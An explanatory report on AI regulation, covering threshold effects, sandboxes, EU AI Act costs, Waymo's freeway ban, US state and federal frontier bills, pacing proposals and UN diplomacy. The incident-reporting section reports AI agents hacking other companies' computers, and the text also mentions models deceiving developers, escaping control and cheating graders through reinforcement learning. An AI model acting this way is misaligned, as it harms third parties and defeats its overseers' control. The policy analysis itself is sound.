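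Aghion and colleagues use a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7 per cent, about as much as a 2.6 per cent tax on profits would. Annual growth falls from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent, which would leave the economy about 3 per cent smaller after 30 years. Most of the loss occurs because companies above a certain size innovate less. The estimate doesn't include what employees gain from a works council or safety committee.

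The rules discouraged incremental patents but not radical innovation, because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants an innovation big enough to justify crossing it.

Many AI rules also start at a threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power or revenue, and a developer might deliberately keep a model just below it. The extra duties are too small to matter to a leading lab, but a mid-sized company could well hold back. If the French pattern applied, such a threshold would discourage small improvements but not large ones. That would be bad for safety, because people can learn from each small step before taking the next. Duties that increase gradually with a model's abilities would avoid the problem, though they would be harder to write and enforce.

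### The UK's regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first in 2015, and over 50 countries have followed. By July 2019, the FCA had accepted 118 of the 375 firms that had applied, in five rounds. Each accepted firm got a case officer, who helped it design the test and understand the rules.

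*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms already in the FCA's sandbox with firms that would join in a later round. Entry raised the capital a firm attracted over the next two years by 15 per cent, or about $700,000, and made it 50 per cent more likely to raise any. The comparison is sensible because the FCA eventually chose both groups, but the timing of entry wasn't random, and a firm may have applied just when its product was ready to sell.

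The evidence that the sandbox helps firms survive is weaker. By the time of the study, 75 per cent of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60 per cent of similar firms that had never joined. But the FCA picks firms with original products and good testing plans, so more of them would probably have survived even without the sandbox.

Small and young firms benefited more, and the extra money came especially from foreign investors and investors new to the firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This suggests that the sandbox worked by reducing doubt about the rules, the same doubt that seems to have driven investors away from Europe after GDPR.

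These figures don't measure whether customers were safer. For AI, a sandbox suits a product whose failures stay within the trial, such as software that sorts patients in one hospital. It offers much less protection against a frontier model, because one customer could use the model to attack people outside the trial.

### Estimates of what the EU's AI Act costs

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but most of its duties on high-risk systems have yet to apply. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machines, according to an editor's note on Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. Figures for the cost of these duties are therefore still forecasts, and most come from people with a stake in the rules.

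The European Commission originally estimated that a company would pay at most €10,000. It has since said that several of its estimates may be too low, as Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, puts the initial cost for a 50-person maker of a high-risk product at €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the association's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), takes the lower figure from a study for the Commission and the higher one from the German AI Association, another industry group.

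Much of the gap comes from the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking products. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included this cost, hundreds of thousands of euros, in a 2021 estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies already had such a system. Their objection probably holds for companies that make medical devices but not for many software start-ups.

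In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the law, including the postponement, and estimated that they could save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from dropping a general duty to ensure staff understand AI. Postponing the high-risk rules would save €68 million to €204 million. The largest saving is therefore unrelated to testing dangerous systems. A short course for staff may not have made anyone safer, since there is evidence that people who know a little about AI rely on it too much. DIGITALEUROPE puts the total cost of the law at €3.3 billion a year, so if both figures are right, the amendments would remove up to about an eighth of it.

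Some of the burden came from poor preparation, because the technical standards that companies need to show them how to comply were late. *Making digital regulation work* describes interviews with 23 AI providers by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm. The paper calls the timetable unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also reports slow progress on standards and guidelines.

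Writing detailed rules earlier would give developers certainty, but such rules soon go out of date, according to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Broad principles are more adaptable but leave developers unsure what is required. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mainly with principles and close supervision, then adding more specific rules over time. It assumes that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty. A 50-person company may not be able to, so the same approach could be right for the largest labs and wrong for everyone else.

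Bonefeld-Dahl also describes a project that the law apparently stopped. Animals kept setting off a factory's safety barriers at night and shutting down production, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects. It abandoned the camera after looking at the paperwork, which included security tests and evidence about bias. The tests never took place, so nobody will find out whether the camera worked well enough to prevent many hours of lost production or would sometimes have mistaken a worker for an animal, in which case the law may have saved a life.

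American state laws on frontier models are too new for before-and-after studies like those of GDPR.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show that an AI product can spread while regulators keep the power to stop it. In California, a company needs one permit to run cars with nobody at the wheel and another to charge passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides more than half a million rides a week.

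Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from the choice of comparison alone. The data are much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over that distance.

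On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it couldn't yet fix.

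The ban may have prevented a terrible accident. Road workers have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and every car with the same software may make the same mistake. But many passengers will now travel with a human driver instead. Suppose Waymo would have driven 10 million freeway miles a month, and human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. If Waymo's 82 per cent advantage also held on freeways, human drivers would have about eight more injury crashes a month over those miles, and the ban would have to prevent at least that many to make people safer. The advantage may well be smaller on freeways, because Waymo built most of its record on city streets.

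Working out how much regulation delayed Waymo is just as difficult. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, where the rules are lighter, in October 2020. California didn't let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Stricter rules may explain part of that gap, but San Francisco is also a much harder place to drive, and Waymo's software improved in the meantime.

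California's rules contributed to the end of Cruise, General Motors' driverless car subsidiary. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. The state suspended the company's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later. Waymo, a competitor, kept its permits and expanded. The suspension may have protected the public and the reputation of driverless cars, or it may have ended a company that would have fixed its faults and competed with Waymo on price.

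Regulators could learn more about the effects of safety rules by introducing permissions in stages. California could allow driverless freeway rides in half of its eligible areas, chosen at random, and compare injuries between the two halves. The count should include everyone on the freeways, including people in other cars. Injury crashes are common enough for such a trial to produce a result within a reasonable time. The same method would work for many everyday uses of AI. It can't measure how well a rule prevents a catastrophe that has never happened, so for those risks officials have to rely on tests, near misses and judgement.

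## The rules governments have chosen and whether they can work across borders

Most AI laws try to regulate systems that could do serious harm without burdening other developers. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies that train the largest models. South Korea's AI Basic Act combines the two methods. China requires companies to register many public chatbots before launch.

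### What applies in December 2026

Much of this legislation has not yet taken effect. The European dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the American ones from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

| Law | In force in December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses, duties on general-purpose models, labels on AI-made content | Duties on high-risk systems, from December 2027 and August 2028 |
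| California's SB 53 | All main duties, since January 2026 | Possible changes to its definitions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | All duties, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Nothing | Most duties from 1 January 2027, yearly audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | All main duties, since January 2026 | Fines, after a grace period of at least a year |
| China's rules on generative AI | Security checks and registration, since August 2023 | |

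The EU's newest rules took effect on 2 December. They include the 2026 amendments' bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes.

The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume it is obeying the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. The extra time will still help if the other standards arrive well before December 2027, but otherwise companies will face the same uncertainty again.

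### Risk tiers and size thresholds

The AI Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It sets heavy requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and light ones for chatbots, which must tell people they are talking to a machine. It sets no requirements for most other software, generally including weather models.

Sorting AI systems by use works badly for general-purpose models, because their developers can't know what customers will do with them. The EU therefore added separate duties for these models. The strictest apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. In the American states, the heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have annual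 revenue above $500 million.

A computing threshold is easy to apply, since a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts. But the threshold is based on the computing used to train a model, not on how dangerous the model is. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 7 × 10²⁵ the next. The American laws would then not cover the newer model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

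Lawmakers can keep adjusting the threshold. New York lets its regulator write detailed rules, while a California agency can only recommend new definitions to the legislature (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). New York can probably react faster, but companies there will be less sure what next year's rules require.

The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, even those with dangerous models. California partly closes this gap by requiring every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report with each new model and to report serious incidents.

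### Exemptions and sandboxes

New York exempts accredited universities when they do academic research. California doesn't, though few universities could afford to train a model that large. The EU exempts AI built solely for scientific research, and China's rules don't cover models that a company never offers to the public. China's exemption saves researchers a lot of paperwork, but an agent can escape its developer's control before anyone releases it.

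Vitalik Buterin predicted that governments would exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. The AI Act does exempt military and national security uses, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. These laws therefore wouldn't have covered the use of AI to choose targets in Iran.

Every EU country must have a regulatory sandbox for AI by 2 August 2027. The first high-risk rules apply four months later, so a start-up that enters a sandbox on the August deadline and tests its product for six months will finish after it has to comply. Start-ups that build AI into products such as machines will have a year before their rules apply. Countries that want their sandboxes to help start-ups covered by the first rules should open them early.

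### Incident reporting

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A short deadline helps other possible victims protect themselves, though an early report may be wrong about the cause.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. SB 53 did not cover the July hack by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The definition covers a loss of control that injures someone, a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases risk. An agent that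 breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone can fall outside all of these. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped.

Airlines report near misses as well as crashes, and AI companies could do the same. Reporting near misses would be a small burden compared with delaying a release, and incidents that do no harm are the safest to learn from. Companies may fail to notice or admit what went wrong, so California and Illinois protect employees who work on safety if they report a serious danger, but New York's law has no such protection.

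### Approval before release

None of the American state laws requires official approval before a company releases a model. Under California's "trust but verify" approach, large developers must write, publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this as a response to the evidence dilemma, because it produces information about the risks before the state commits to detailed rules. Every three months, developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which a rule that applied only to releases would not cover.

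The weakness of holding companies to their own plans is that a vague plan contains fewer commitments they could break. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the company followed its own plan, so a developer with a poor plan could pass.

California passed two more laws on audits in 2026. Neither requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to prepare recommendations on compulsory audits, embedded auditors and kill switches. His office announced next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

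China comes closest to requiring approval before release. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment mostly covers forbidden content, including political content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model won't help a hacker or evade its operators. The EU will require high-risk systems to be assessed before sale, but most makers will be able to assess their own.

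### Fines and liability

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion a year. New York and Illinois will allow $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same lab. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A small fine can still embarrass a company in front of customers and investors, but it won't make a lab give up a profitable launch.

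Fines go to the state, while liability rules, such as the EU's new ones for software, compensate victims. California's voluntary audit scheme is meant to connect liability with prevention. If someone later sues an audited company over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability. This seems a sensible compromise, because a developer has a reason to pay for an audit but can't use the certificate to escape every claim.

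### Three bills in Congress

The federal government still relies on promises, mainly the September accord with six AI companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as self-regulation. According to Stan, besides hiring auditors, the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards of their own choosing by 31 January.

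Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied consumer and AI safety groups had already asked the Senate for more, in a letter calling for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws.

Members of Congress have since put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

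| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main safeguard | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government standards, tested before internal or public use |

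The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest of the proposals and the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, including when an agent breaks into a stranger's computers.

Its main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will be 6 to 23 times as long by then.

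None of the bills would override stronger state laws, although the president signed an order against differing state rules in December 2025. Differing rules cost companies money, but the problem is limited for frontier models. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should have to publish safety plans. A lab can probably use most of the same plan everywhere.

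Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suggests it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft. Critics of the draft suspected Anthropic of wanting weak rules for itself, which is the opposite of David Sacks's suspicion that labs want heavy rules.

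### Proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could help build these tools without deciding yet when to use them.

Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, but his November plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If a lab that produces a much stronger model every four months stopped all work on the next one for 75 days each time, the gap between models would grow to about six and a half months. The lab would then produce fewer than four generations in two years instead of six. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

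Sacks's complaint about fixed costs is a fair objection to the plan's audits, but it is a weaker objection to the waiting period, because waiting would slow the leading labs most and give their rivals time to catch up.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

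perplexity = 2^*a*, where *a* is the average of −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave four words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, then *a* is 2 and the perplexity is 4, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a perplexity that no lab's model could go below without permission.

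Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on this measure four days later and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at completing tasks, including hacking, without making it better at predicting text. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to cheat their graders.

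Kaplan works for a competitor, but his criticism seems right. Tests of hacking, biology and AI research would measure the dangers more directly, though the strongest models already exceed what some of those tests can measure. Sacks's earlier warning about a cartel also applies more to this proposal than to Amodei's, because the labs would agree with one another on how fast to compete. A public body should set the limits, or at least approve them.

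The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's testing centre set limits on how quickly a company's models improve and require people to oversee AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research.

### Rivalry and shared dangers

Any American limit on AI raises the objection that China will continue without one. Yoshua Bengio answers that rivals share an interest in preventing misuse. A criminal can use an American model against China or a Chinese model against America, so each country has reason to guard its models.

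Suppose each unguarded model costs both countries 3 points in expected damage, and guarding its own model costs a country 1 point.

| | Rival guards its model | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Country guards its model | −1 | −4 |
| Country doesn't | −3 | −6 |

The country does 2 points better by guarding its model, whatever its rival does. It gains another 3 points if the rival guards its own model, so it should be willing to share its methods. A treaty would help but isn't essential.

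Now suppose a country loses 4 points by adopting the safeguard, because it slows the country's whole AI industry. If both countries adopt it, each loses 4 in total, which is better than the 6 each loses if neither does. But each country does 1 point better by dropping it, whatever its rival does, so neither can trust the other without some way of checking. Bengio's argument is therefore strong for filters, DNA screening and incident warnings, but much weaker for a long wait between models, where each country still gains by dropping the safeguard and an agreement needs inspection.

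Even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. An agreement on AI would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count nuclear material, but anyone with a stolen model can copy it onto a few disks. Inspectors could check large data centres more easily than they could check what people do with finished models.

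### What the United States and China have put in writing

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained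 that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Without a text, nobody knows what "involved" means, and even an officer who approves a target every 86 seconds would count as involved. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed a narrower principle, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included it in its written summary of the meeting, but it came with no method of inspection. The two governments have shown that they can talk about AI, but they haven't published any shared limit on frontier models.

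### The Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

The UN offers other countries a way into these talks. In July 2026, 170 countries attended its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. António Guterres said 111 of them had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in September, up from three in 2017.

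Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, co-led the Dialogue's work on safety with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. In their article *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they call for independent tests against agreed thresholds before release. They also propose a common safety baseline built from existing international principles and standards, and a formal route for the UN's scientific panel to inform the negotiations before the next meeting in May.

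They also propose a few sandboxes that work across borders, like those financial regulators already run. If Costa Rica and Kenya accepted each other's test results, a small company could test a medical tool once and sell it in both countries. This is probably the easiest form of cooperation to start, because it needs only two willing regulators, but it wouldn't do much to contain a frontier model.

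On 23 November Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. He wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that can't afford to implement it. He doesn't expect every country to adopt the same laws. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026, in Chinese) reports his view that no single model suits them all, but that comparable assessments and shared terms would help them work together.

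A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but it is reasonable for agreeing on a common vocabulary and a format for incident reports. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. Guterres has no power to make the United States or China accept oversight, and he said that the ability to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies.

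The summit also took up a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. In a video message, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to accept its principles before they could sell in a country's market. Such a condition has more force than a declaration, because a company that ignores the UN may still want European customers. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, couldn't exert the same pressure alone.

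### Why poorer countries want protection and computing power

Mottley told the summit that safety and inclusion can't be separated, because a country must be able to understand and regulate AI to protect its people. Poorer countries mostly use models that foreign companies built and tested in other languages. The UN panel's November brief on building AI capacity recommends that countries test models in their own languages to find where they "fall short or are unsafe".

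Such testing takes computing power, as does adapting an open-weight model to local needs. Participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. If ten countries each need 200 processors for one month a year, they would need 2,000 if each bought its own, but only 200 if they took turns. Sharing works less well in an emergency, when all ten may need the processors in the same week. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest in this kind of capacity, but doesn't require them to.

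Restricting the release of an AI model can leave those without access less safe. Project Glasswing eventually reached organisations in more than 15 countries, so most of the UN's 193 members probably had none taking part. Those countries still benefit when Microsoft fixes Windows, but nobody in the project had much reason to look for flaws in a tax system that a local contractor built for one Caribbean government. If an open-weight model of similar ability appears six months later, that tax office will only then be able to start searching its code, six months after a New York bank with access could.

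Giving more countries early access would raise the risk of a leak. If each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the model, the chance that at least one of 150 leaks it is 14 per cent, and adding 50 national cyber defence teams would raise that to 18 per cent. That may be worth accepting to protect dozens of countries. Alternatively, the developer could keep the model to itself and search those countries' software for flaws on their behalf, though a government might hesitate to send its code to a foreign company.

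National controls make this access less reliable. The US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models in June, and in October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but it exempts technology that is already public and doesn't cover access through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A hospital that depends on one foreign model could lose it because of an unrelated dispute.

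Mottley agreed that an AI lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a kill switch to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she said. A kill switch would protect Barbados from a faulty model that its own ministries use, but it wouldn't stop an agent running on a computer abroad. A court in Bridgetown might also struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets in the country. Caribbean countries would have a better chance if they negotiated these terms together, or if the United States made its labs liable to foreign victims as well as American ones.
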